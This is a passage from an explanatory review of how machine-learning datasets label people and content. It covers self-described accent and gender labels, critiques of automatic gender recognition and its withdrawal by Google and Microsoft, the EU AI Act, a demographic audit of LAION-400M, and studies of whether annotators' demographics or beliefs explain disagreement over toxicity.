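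Asking narrower questions can make self-descriptions more comparable. Reid and Williams suggest that Mozilla could prompt speakers separately for region, first language and strength of accent. Communities of speakers can also agree on a list of labels. Mozilla Foundation introduced "variants" for this purpose, with up to ten per language. Swahili speakers could use them to separate Congolese Swahili from Chimwiini. The two differ in grammar and vocabulary, but Common Voice had previously treated them as accents. An individual who dislikes the list is still outvoted, but by other speakers of the language rather than by a company or a linguist.

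### Self-stated gender in Casual Conversations

Meta built a dataset that records gender as participants state it. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Researchers use the videos to check whether programs that process faces or speech work equally well for different people. An earlier version offered only "male", "female" and "other", and *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) notes that very few of its videos showed people who had chosen "other" or declined to answer.

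For the second version, Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues (2022) proposed seven options in *Casual Conversations v2*: cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary, a box for writing something else, and "prefer not to say". ("Cis" means someone's gender matches the sex recorded at birth.) They also gave participants definitions of the terms. Participants therefore chose their own labels, but mostly from a list somebody else had written. Most chose "cis man" or "cis woman", so the dataset may still have too few people in the other groups for precise comparisons.

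Participants also stated their age, language, disabilities and location, but trained annotators labelled skin tone and vocal pitch. Hazirbas and colleagues had annotators label pitch because most people find it hard to classify their own voices. The annotators heard only the audio, so that a speaker's appearance wouldn't influence them. A sample record in the paper lists someone as a transgender man with a high-pitched voice. A stranger who heard only the recording might have labelled him a woman, but the dataset records gender and pitch separately.

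This division of labour follows the knowledge argument quite closely, since each label comes from whoever is better placed to supply it. Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) also states that human validators verify all the labels, and it is less clear how the division fits with that statement. A validator can check that someone filled in the form properly, but can hardly verify a self-stated gender by watching the video.

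The licence lets developers use the gender labels to check whether a speech recogniser makes more mistakes for women, but not to train a model, such as a gender classifier. Researchers can still use the dataset to test models that guess gender, with each participant's own answer as the gold label. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), for example, used both versions of Casual Conversations in tests that included estimating demographic attributes from video and audio.

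### Letting users correct the guess

Quaresmini and Zanotti want people to be able to correct a classifier's prediction of their gender. In their design, a program predicts a user's gender from a photograph and shows the prediction, and the user has five seconds to correct it to "man", "woman" or "non-binary". The correction is final, and the program keeps the photograph and the correction for training only if the user agrees. At first, the classifier would never predict "non-binary", because its training data has only two categories, but it could learn to from users' corrections.

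Some details of the program don't fit well with the principle that users should make the final decision. If a user doesn't respond within five seconds, the program treats its guess as confirmed. It also returns to the original guess if the user types a word that isn't on its list, so someone who entered "agender" after being labelled "woman" would still be labelled "woman" in the output. Quaresmini and Zanotti say that developers can extend the list. Recording unrecognised answers and silence as "unknown" would probably fit their argument better.

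They consider the objection that people might lie, for instance to get a women's discount on a bus ticket. They reply that nobody should use automatic gender recognition to decide who gets a benefit or who can use a service, as the women-only app Giggle did. Without a benefit at stake, people have little reason to lie. An online clothes shop might acceptably use it to choose whether to open at the women's or men's section, provided that customers can correct the guess before it takes effect.

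But if so little depends on the guess, the shop could just ask. Quaresmini and Zanotti accept that their design is slower and less automatic than ordinary gender recognition, and think the gain in fairness justifies this. That answers people who want the classifier to work alone, but it is a weaker answer to people who would drop the classifier, because asking without guessing first would give users the same control without misgendering anyone. The main practical advantage they offer is that corrections could help build more inclusive datasets, but voluntary answers to a plain question could do that too.

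Their design also gives most of the work to the people whom classifiers most often mislabel. A woman whom the program labels correctly can ignore the message, while a transgender man may have to correct it repeatedly. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that this burden may be unjust and leave the problem for future work.

### Blank fields and scraped photographs

Self-description gives no label when people don't answer. In Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, the speaker's gender is missing for 39% of English clips, compared with 29% in Mozilla's Swahili data and 13% in its Spanish data. Counting speakers instead of clips gives a higher figure, presumably because people who record many clips are more likely to fill in their profiles. MFA's *Common Voice English*, a summary of an earlier version from the makers of a tool that aligns speech with text, lists gender as unknown for 52,824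 of 71,160 speakers, or 74%. In *CASPER* (2025), a dataset of spontaneous speech, 14% of the 208 speakers did not specify an accent.

Missing labels can distort an audit if the people who leave a field blank differ from those who fill it in. Suppose a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for women who state their gender and 20% wrong for women who don't. An auditor using stated gender will report an error rate of 10% for women. Asking annotators to fill the gaps would reduce this problem but override people who had chosen not to answer. Supporters of self-description can reply that a blank is better than a guess, and that dataset makers can do more to get answers. Meta, which paid its participants, lists a gender label for all 5,567, though some of those labels may be "prefer not to say".

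Photographs from the web are a harder case because usually nobody asked the people in them anything. Porgali and colleagues note that the 108,501 face images in the FairFace dataset came from the internet and that crowd workers labeled gender. People who have stated their gender online haven't necessarily agreed to let their photographs be used as training data. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that researchers have built datasets of non-binary people's faces, typically by taking pictures from social networks without consent, and have not made the datasets public.

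Supporters could tell developers to stop using such photographs for work on gender and to pay volunteers instead, but the resulting datasets would be much smaller and more expensive. A cheaper option is to label how people look instead of their gender. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* describes a dataset in which annotators marked people as "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". An annotator can reasonably judge how a person looks to them without claiming to know the person's gender. For some purposes this label is also more relevant. A researcher who wants to know whether a captioning program describes feminine-looking people as nurses needs labels for appearance rather than gender identity.

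### Does the label predict the errors?

Accents raise a similar problem, because a speaker's own description may not indicate what a listener or speech recogniser will find difficult. In *Bias against accented speech from voting instead of transcribing*, a discussion on Mozilla's forum, Salsman argued that people often cannot identify their accents precisely in terms that others understand. Salsman proposed measuring formants instead, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. A program would measure them in each recording and group speakers with similar vowels.

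A reply on behalf of Common Voice defended self-description as a good start because it needs no specialists, so it can work for thousands of languages, and because the project never misclassifies anyone. Salsman answered that formant measurements wouldn't need specialists either and would probably be better at finding people who sound alike. Salsman suggested naming the resulting groups after places, ethnicities or both. But formants leave out parts of an accent, such as rhythm, and somebody would still have to decide how many groups to make and choose their names.

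Some evidence suggests that people's descriptions of their accents match how they sound. Sanabria and colleagues ran recordings through a program trained to identify languages and plotted speakers by the similarity of the program's internal representations of them. Speakers with the same accent label mostly appeared close together, and Kenyan and Nigerian speakers were near each other. The researchers checked this by eye for the six most common accents and used the linguist's edited labels, so the result doesn't show that rarer or unedited descriptions would match speech as well.

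An auditor also doesn't need an accent label to find out which speakers a recogniser transcribes poorly, because comparing its output with a correct transcript gives an error rate for each speaker. The label helps explain what the speakers with high error rates have in common. The auditor could combine several kinds of information to explain this, such as the speaker's own description, their first language and measurements of their vowels. If speakers who call themselves "Nigerian" have high error rates only when they learned English late, the developer would want to know both facts.

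Choosing the label also doesn't let speakers control whether developers use their recordings. In Common Voice, up to three volunteers listen to a clip and vote on whether it matches the written sentence. A clip that gets two negative votes stays out of the official training and test sets. Salsman argued that volunteers can't reliably tell an unfamiliar accent from a mistake, so they may reject clips because of how the speaker talks. Mozilla's representatives replied that all accents are welcome under the guidelines and that the project still releases rejected clips. One suggested checking a random sample of those clips to count how many had been rejected for accent.

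## The view that some labels should not be assigned at all

Critics who hold the fifth view want developers to abandon automatic gender recognition, the software that assigns a gender label from a face, a voice or text, instead of making it more accurate. They can still accept gender labels that people give themselves. Quaresmini and Zanotti, by contrast, would let a program guess someone's gender as long as that person can correct it.

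### How researchers treated gender

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examines what gender recognition researchers mean by gender. Keyes searched the archives of seven leading journals and conferences and found 58 papers, published between 1995 and 2017, that either developed gender recognition or used it to test a more general method. Keyes then checked whether each paper assumed, openly or implicitly, that there are only two genders, that a person's gender can't change, and that it depends on visible features of the body.

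| Papers | Only two genders | Can't change | Depends on the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on gender | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Used gender as a test case | 96.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 58 | 94.8% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

The first column is hard to dispute, since a reader can usually see how many labels a dataset has. The other two columns took more interpretation. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a photograph tagged as female showed "a man in a wig". Keyes counts this as treating gender as unchangeable because the researchers didn't consider that the person might be transgender. Keyes apparently did all the coding alone, so there is no agreement score for these judgements. The papers outside the 72.4% did not all accept that gender can change, since many of them didn't discuss it.

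Keyes also read 12 papers, mostly about social media, that used gender recognition as a research tool. None mentioned transgender people or noted any limits in how the software models gender. A study that relies on a two-category classifier can't report anything about non-binary users, so a researcher who didn't consider them at the start is unlikely to notice the omission from the results.

Other researchers have tried to fix the software by adding transgender people to the training data. Keyes accepts that this can work technically but objects that the software would still assign a gender from outside. In Keyes's view, self-knowledge determines gender, so no system can be inclusive of transgender people if it decides their gender without their consent.

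### What transgender people expected

For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people by phone, because transgender people are among those gender recognition software is most likely to mislabel. The participants included non-binary people and three people who worked in technology. The interviewers chose examples of possible uses in marketing, security and robotics that weren't obviously good or bad, and asked participants to imagine the software getting their gender right and getting it wrong.

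All 13 participants had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to the people using such a system. They disagreed about how much a machine's mistake would hurt. Seven thought it would be worse than the same mistake by a person, some because they expected a computer's verdict to seem more objective or thought they would have no chance to correct it. Three thought it would be about the same, and three thought it would be less bad, including one who would conclude that the machine was stupid.

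The participants were 13 volunteers reacting to hypothetical scenarios. Their interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it would. Hamidi and colleagues also draw a milder conclusion than Keyes does, saying they are not necessarily arguing for eliminating gender recognition. They advise developers to leave gender out where they don't need it, and otherwise to tell users how the system uses gender, let them opt out and let them define their own.

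### Three separate claims

The case for abandoning gender recognition combines three logically independent claims: that nobody can infer gender from appearance, that inferring it harms people, and that developers don't need it.

The first claim is true if it means that appearance doesn't settle someone's gender, but false if it means that a guess is no better than chance. Classifiers' guesses match most people's own answers, although they do considerably worse for transgender people. The claim also depends on Keyes's premise about self-knowledge, which many people reject. Even someone who accepts the premise could think a fallible guess is good enough for some purposes, as it is in medicine and weather forecasting. Whether a wrong guess about gender is acceptable depends on what happens to the person as a result, which is the subject of the second claim.

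Some of the harm comes from mistakes. Keyes describes proposals for software that alerts an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. If the software classified a transgender woman as a man, she might have to show identification, leave or deal with the police. Another proposal is a billboard that advertises cars to men and dresses to women. A mistake there would be less dangerous but still unpleasant.

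Better software would reduce these harms, but interview participants also feared software that worked well. One, a technologist, worried that opponents of transgender rights could use it to out and track any transgender person. Greater accuracy would make that easier, so improving the software would not answer this argument for abandoning it.

But people can cause the same harms without software. Quaresmini and Zanotti describe the reported case of a transgender woman who joined Giggle, the women-only app. The gender recognition software accepted her, but a human reviewer later looked at her picture, classified her as a man and blocked her. Removing the software would not have protected her, because the app would still have judged members by their appearance. Software could, however, check every passer-by, which a human reviewer can't do.

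Keyes asks designers whether a product has to be gendered, and whether gender is really what they want to know. For example, an advertiser looking for people who will buy a dress can probably learn more from their past purchases than from their faces, though Keyes acknowledges that tracking people's behaviour raises problems of its own. One person Hamidi and colleagues interviewed suggested that a robot should ask for someone's name and use it, so that it would never need a pronoun.

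A developer who doesn't need gender labels can drop them without settling the first two claims. But developers have to check this for each product, and the answer won't always be the same. For example, a blind person may want to know who is in the room, which sighted people can roughly tell by looking. "A tall person with a beard" might be enough, or the blind person might reasonably want the same first impression as everyone else.

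### What Google and Microsoft withdrew

On February 19, 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service, which labels what appears in an image, replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with labels such as "person". Google's stated reason, in Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* (2020), researchers had found that Google allowed these labels but didn't offer a gender classifier. Google therefore gave up less than some competitors would have. The release notes list no later change that restored the gendered labels.

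Microsoft did sell gender classification, and its reasons for withdrawing it were closer to the second claim. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, published in June 2022, warned that customers could misuse the predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. New customers lost access to gender predictions that month, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023, to stop using them. Microsoft also withdrew predictions of emotion, age, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up from general use. It planned to keep using these capabilities in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

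By 2026, Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* listed the gender and emotion attributes as retired. Customers with a responsible use for the other withdrawn features, such as age or make-up, can ask Microsoft for access. Approved customers can still detect glasses, masks and headwear, and measure which way a head is turned.

Microsoft's captioning service, by contrast, still uses "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, though developers can choose to replace them with "person". Microsoft's *Overview* of the service warns that a caption may call a male-identifying person a woman, and recommends the version that supports neutral captions. It's hard to see why a guess that is too risky as a face attribute should be the default in a caption. Captions are perhaps harder to use for sorting people automatically, but a program can easily search them for the word "woman".

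### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by data about their bodies, such as facial images. Since February 2, 2025, it has prohibited systems that use such data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The prohibition doesn't cover gender, so it doesn't stop a shop from guessing customers' gender from their faces.

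The Act also sets duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, including those that infer "sensitive or protected" attributes from biometric data. It is debatable whether gender is one of these attributes. EU equality law protects people from sex discrimination, but the Act's explanatory text refers to a list of sensitive data in EU privacy law that leaves out sex and gender. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

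Another rule, which is easier to apply to gender, requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it, with some exceptions for law enforcement. The Act sets August 2, 2026 as the start date for this rule. A program that guesses gender from a username or a writing style doesn't use biometric data, so these rules don't cover it.

### Recording what people can see or hear

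A developer who accepts the critics' first claim can record the evidence and leave out the conclusion. For example, "woman" could become "has long hair and wears make-up", "Scottish accent" could become "pronounces the 'r' in 'car'", and "toxic" could become "contains a threat or a slur". People who disagree about what makes someone a woman can usually agree about whether a person is wearing make-up.

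These labels still take some judgement. Somebody must decide what length of hair counts as long, and an annotator can't tell whether "I will take this bitch out" is a threat without knowing whether it refers to a dog.

The disputed category can also return when someone combines the features. Suppose that half the people in a dataset are women. Long hair is found on 70% of the women and 10% of the men, and visible make-up on 60% of the women and 5% of the men. If the two features are unrelated within each gender, the odds that someone with both is a woman are:

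(0.70 / 0.10) × (0.60 / 0.05) = 7 × 12 = 84 to 1

That is a probability of about 99%. For someone with neither feature, the odds of being a woman are (0.30 / 0.90) × (0.40 / 0.95) ≈ 0.14 to 1, a probability of about 12%. A program that picked the more likely gender would therefore classify every woman with short hair and no make-up as a man. In this example, that is 12% of all women. Nobody had to label the gender of the people the program classifies.

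Some existing classifiers may already work rather like this. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that hairstyle seems to matter a lot even in systems that are supposed to analyse only the face. Microsoft similarly explains in its documentation that it restricts the hair, facial hair and make-up features because customers could use them to try to infer identity.

People can dispute a written definition of toxicity. A rule that a comment is toxic if it contains a threat or a slur, for example, would miss a calmly worded argument for expelling a religious minority. A researcher could count the sounds that differ from a standard and call the total "accent strength", but would first have to choose whose speech is the standard.

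Whether the features are enough without a label depends on how they will be used. An engineer who wants to know which vowels a speech recogniser gets wrong can record the vowels without labelling the accent, but a moderator who has a list of a comment's features still has to decide whether to remove the comment.

### Measuring unequal treatment without labels

The most serious objection to abandoning the labels is that nobody could then measure whether a system treats women worse than men. Even if a developer stopped recording gender, a model trained on millions of captioned photographs that show men as doctors and women as nurses could still learn that pattern.

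Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, show how much an audit can find once the labels exist. LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with text. It had no gender or race labels for the people in it, so Girrbach and colleagues produced them automatically:

1. A detection program drew a box around each person. After the researchers discarded the smallest boxes, about 200 million remained.
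2. Three AI models labelled a sample of three million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" (people of different genders in one box) or "unclear".
3. The researchers selected 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a classifier.
4. The classifier labelled all 200 million boxes. A second classifier assigned one of seven racial or ethnic groups, or "unclear".

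Two reviewers checked 648 images. They and the gender classifier disagreed only over whether an image was unclear or mixed, never over "male" versus "female". On race, the classifier agreed with the reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.64 and 0.65). These checks only compare outside judgements, so they can't show whether the labels match how the people pictured would describe themselves. For this audit, perceived gender may be the more useful label, since a model trained on the images also learns from appearances.

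About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole dataset, the share of people who looked Black was 51% higher, and the share who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high. A caption describes the whole image, so some of these people may be detectives or victims, but a model could still learn to associate them with crime.

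Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether models pick up the dataset's gender patterns. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images with that word in the caption that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured how strongly CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, associated the word with each gender:

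d = (average match with images of women − average match with images of men) / standard deviation of all the matches

A positive d means the model associates the word more with women. A straight line based on the dataset's figures accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in d between words, depending on the test images. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers counted how many generated people looked female, and the line accounted for about 64% of the variation.

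This is good evidence that the models' associations follow the data, though it doesn't show that rebalancing the images would remove 64% of the bias. Stable Diffusion also learned from a related but larger collection. One of the three models that labelled the original sample also judged gender in the generated pictures, so relying on the same cues in both, such as clothes, could have made the match look closer. Still, the comparison required gender labels.

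### Keeping audit labels out of products

Critics of gender recognition can reply that an auditor may need labels that a product doesn't. The auditor uses them to calculate totals, and the people photographed need never encounter them, whereas a product may use a label to decide which advertisement someone sees or whether a door opens. The AI Act makes a similar distinction, since its ban on inferring race doesn't cover labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

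Girrbach and colleagues try to limit their gender and race labels and classifiers to research on bias, providing them only on request to people who accept their terms. But they also publicly released computer-written captions for the people in the bounding boxes. Two of the four captions printed in the paper describe the person as a woman, so anyone could probably recover many of the restricted labels by searching the public captions for "woman".

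The audit also required a new gender classifier, the kind of tool the critics want developers to stop building. Restricting access to it may make little difference, because the three models that labelled the original sample are free to download. One of them, Phi-3.5-Vision, comes from Microsoft, which had removed gender prediction from its face service.

Some audits reward a model for guessing gender. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023), in *VISOGENDER*, collected 690 images of people at work and labelled whether each person looked masculine or feminine. In one test, a model chooses between captions such as "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient". In another, it searches for "the doctor and their patient", and the researchers check whether masculine-looking doctors dominate the top results. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that a model must predict gender accurately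 to do well on the first test, which would be worrying if someone used that ability for surveillance. The search test fits the critics' reply much better, because only the auditor needs the gender labels.

Neither dataset can show how models treat non-binary people, because the labels for individuals allow only two genders. Girrbach and colleagues recommend that future image collections let people identify themselves where possible. Keyes also wants an audit that tests leading gender classifiers on photographs of transgender people. Its organisers would have to persuade people to state their gender and provide photographs, and some would have good reason to refuse.

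## Does disagreement about toxicity follow who the annotators are?

Suppose that 40 out of 100 annotators call a comment toxic and the other 60 call it harmless. If most of the 40 are gay and most of the 60 are straight, using the majority label discards the gay annotators' opinions, and will probably do so again on similar comments. If the 40 have nothing in common, the majority label still discards their opinions, but it doesn't consistently exclude one group's opinions. If many of the 40 would change their answer next week, their opinions are less worth keeping.

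The answer therefore matters differently to each of the first three views. People who believe in one correct label can dismiss random disagreement as error much more easily than disagreement that follows race or politics. Supporters of a written definition would have more reason to consult the groups concerned before writing it if disagreement followed group lines. Perspectivists who assign seats to groups, as jury learning does, need the members of a group to judge somewhat alike, whereas those who model each annotator separately only need each person to judge consistently.

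### What a hint about dialect changes

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A program estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), a set of dialects common among Black Americans. That estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged as offensive 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets and 9% of the inoffensive tweets in English typical of white users.

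The correlations alone don't show that the annotators were wrong. The makers of the smaller collection had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, so its AAE tweets were not typical of the dialect. The experiment that followed is better evidence. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets and had five crowd workers label each one under each of three conditions, with different workers every time. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, or instructions to consider the author's likely race. These are the results for the AAE tweets:

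| What the annotators saw | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of the dialect hint on personal offence.

This study varied what annotators knew, although people often cite it as evidence that labels depend on who the annotators are. The workers in all three conditions came from the same platform, and about 75% of those in the study were white. Some disagreement about these tweets therefore comes from ambiguity, which information about the author can reduce. Some workers may also have answered more leniently because they didn't want to seem prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. The study didn't test whether Black annotators would have called fewer of the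 tweets offensive without any hint, though that is a natural guess.

### Beliefs predict more than race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 US crowd workers, 13% of them Black and 85% white, rate the same 15 posts. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearwords. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Black annotators rated the racist posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59.

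The annotators' beliefs made more difference. The table shows how strongly three of them correlated with ratings of offensiveness.

| Annotator's outlook | Racist posts | AAE posts | Posts with swearwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | Not significant | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | Not significant | 0.25 |

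Squaring the correlation between two variables gives the share of variation in one that the other accounts for. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in annotators' average ratings of the racist posts, and politics for 14%. The difference between Black and white annotators accounts for about 1%, and would account for only about 2% if the two groups had been the same size. These shares would be lower for single ratings, because averaging over five posts removes much of the randomness in each person's answers.

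The figure for racist beliefs also needs care because annotators answered the questions about their beliefs after rating the posts, so the ratings may have influenced the answers. The scale measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". A person who agrees with that post is unlikely to find it offensive, so the correlation partly measures the same opinion twice. That opinion is still a source of disagreement, much like the case that worried Cercas Curry and colleagues, in which annotators won't call a statement sexist because they agree with it.

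In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people label 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators labelled each post, which is closer to how dataset makers normally work. The links with beliefs were mostly in the same direction as in the first study, but fewer were significant. This time, conservatives did rate the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive, perhaps because many of these posts also contained swearwords.

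Research across countries has found similar results. D3CODE, a 2024 dataset by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, contains toxicity ratings from thousands of annotators in several countries and their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. According to Xu and Jurgens, those values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (*Who and What?*, 2026) later reanalysed the ratings of 4,309 of these annotators, with about 32 per comment. They split the annotators randomly into two halves and analysed each separately. "Care", the importance someone attaches to protecting vulnerable people from harm, was the only trait that predicted ratings by itself in both halves; gender, age and country did not.

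A dataset maker who balances annotators by race and gender may therefore still leave out an important range of opinion. Recruiting by belief is harder, because few people would sign up to be annotators on the basis of their racist beliefs.

### Larger and better-balanced samples

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected the comments that Gordon and colleagues later used for jury learning. The 17,280 annotators, all in the US, rated the comments in batches of 20. The researchers estimated how much each trait changed the odds that a person would call a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The last column converts each odds ratio into the new probability for someone who would otherwise have a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic.

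| Trait | Odds ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Considers religion very important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic comments | 1.48 | 39% |
| Aged 18–24 rather than 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Belongs to a racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | 0.78 | 25% |

Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives and liberals. Some of the other differences are large enough to matter to a moderator, but these figures only measure how readily people flag comments in general. Devout and LGBTQ+ annotators both flag more than average, and the odds ratios can't show whether they flag the same comments.

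Kumar and colleagues also looked for the best cutoff in Perspective's toxicity scores above which to hide a comment. With one cutoff for everybody, 37% of decisions matched what annotators wanted to see. Separate cutoffs for demographic groups raised this to 44% at most, and personal cutoffs raised it to 68%.

This comparison is weak evidence that individual taste matters more than group membership. The shared cutoff hid nearly everything, although annotators wanted to hide only about 35% of what it hid. Hiding nothing would therefore have matched their wishes about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal cutoffs did. Kumar and colleagues also appear to have tested each personal cutoff on the same 20 comments they used to choose it, which makes it look better than it would on new comments.

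Having five annotators per comment also makes it hard to compare groups on any particular comment. About 16% of the annotators were LGBTQ+, so if comments were assigned at random, around two in five had no LGBTQ+ annotator.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, designed their data to avoid this problem. They recruited US annotators across combinations of age group and race, and had all 123 judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Removing 19 careless annotators left 104 judgements per conversation, including 21 to 25 from each of four racial groups and 13 from multiracial people. A second set has 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 annotators from the United States and India. "Unsafe" is broader than "toxic" here, since it covers misinformation and political endorsements as well as hate.

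Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits matter more than others. They also found that the racial group whose members agreed most with each other varied by measure, with Latino annotators agreeing most on one and white annotators on two others. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to AI-generated images. Its dataset, DIVE, has many ratings for each of 1,000 prompts, from annotators recruited by combinations of demographic traits.

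### Ratings are not people

Some group differences look much less certain once the analysis accounts for each annotator supplying many ratings. Pei and Jurgens reported systematic differences by annotators' race, age and education in POPQUORN, their 2023 dataset, which includes 13,036 offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments. Maurer and colleagues reproduced significant differences with a model that gave each comment its own baseline, because some comments are more offensive than others. When they also gave each annotator a baseline, because some people are stricter than others, none of the differences remained significant.

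The 13,036 ratings came from only 262 people, who gave about 50 each. If a group includes one very strict person, that person's 50 high ratings look like 50 separate pieces of evidence about the group, though they all reflect one member's judgment.

The groups may still judge toxicity differently. Black annotators' ratings were higher than the comparison group's by 0.18 points on a five-point scale in the first model and by 0.19 points in the second, but the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The 95% confidence interval in the second model ran from about −0.13 to 0.50, which includes both no difference and a fairly large one. A sample of 262 people is small for comparing groups, however many comments they rate.

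Maurer and colleagues' main analysis covered POPQUORN, D3CODE, part of Kumar's data and a hate speech dataset with 1,385 annotators. In POPQUORN and the hate speech data, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. Because the method tests hundreds of possible effects at once, it is designed to shrink small or uncertain ones towards zero, so it could easily miss a modest group difference.

In Kumar's data, only two annotator variables had a clear effect in all three samples: whether the person was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should stay online. Both are nearly the same as asking whether the comment is toxic. Including them in the model could also hide a group difference. An LGBTQ+ annotator who finds a comment toxic will probably want it removed too, and the whole effect may then appear in the model as an effect of wanting removal.

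### How much of the variation demographics explain

Most estimates of how much disagreement demographics explain are low, though they measure different things. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which Deng and colleagues found that observable traits such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

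*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else combined. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator. Both can be true if most tweets are so clear that even a large change in the odds rarely changes the label. But the 92% is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the majority label among women matched the majority label among men for only 74% of tweets. If the label depended almost entirely on the tweet, the two groups should have agreed more often.

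*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) compares several models of safety judgements on the DICES conversations. A model with only a baseline for each annotator and each conversation accounted for about 59% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this to 60%, although these variables by themselves accounted for 28% in the larger model.

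Groups may still matter despite the one-point rise, because the personal baselines in the smaller model had already captured whatever the members of a group had in common. The true share for demographics could be anywhere below 28%, because the rounds used mostly different annotators and the last one also used different conversations.

A low agreement score doesn't show whether disagreement follows who the annotators are. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports almost the same agreement for Kumar's data (0.27) and DICES (0.24), but it also reports that demographics strongly predict the ratings in Kumar's data and only weakly predict those in DICES.

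Some evidence suggests stronger group effects. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) looks for comments that split annotators into opposing camps and tests whether the camps match demographic groups. Ethnicity was linked to the splits in every dataset but one, and gender was also a consistent factor. Group differences are most likely to appear in these divisive comments, which an average over all comments would mix with many that nobody disputes.

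Other often-cited negative results are less relevant to toxicity than they seem. Biester and colleagues (2022) found that annotators' demographics did not consistently explain disagreement, but Xu and Jurgens point out that the study used less socially charged tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether two words have similar meanings.

### A reliable difference can predict very little

Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) added information about annotators' groups to a model like Davani and colleagues', which has a separate head for each annotator, but this improved the model only slightly. They relate this result to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. A group difference can be real and still be nearly useless for predicting how individuals label.

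Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B label the same comment. In group A, 45% call it toxic, and in group B, 55% do. If the groups really had the same opinion, a gap this large would occur less than once in 100,000 such samples, so the difference is reliable. But now try to guess how one person answered:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Guess correctly without knowing the person's group | 50% |
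| Guess correctly knowing the person's group | 55% |
| Two people from the same group disagree | 49.5% |
| Two people from different groups disagree | 50.5% |

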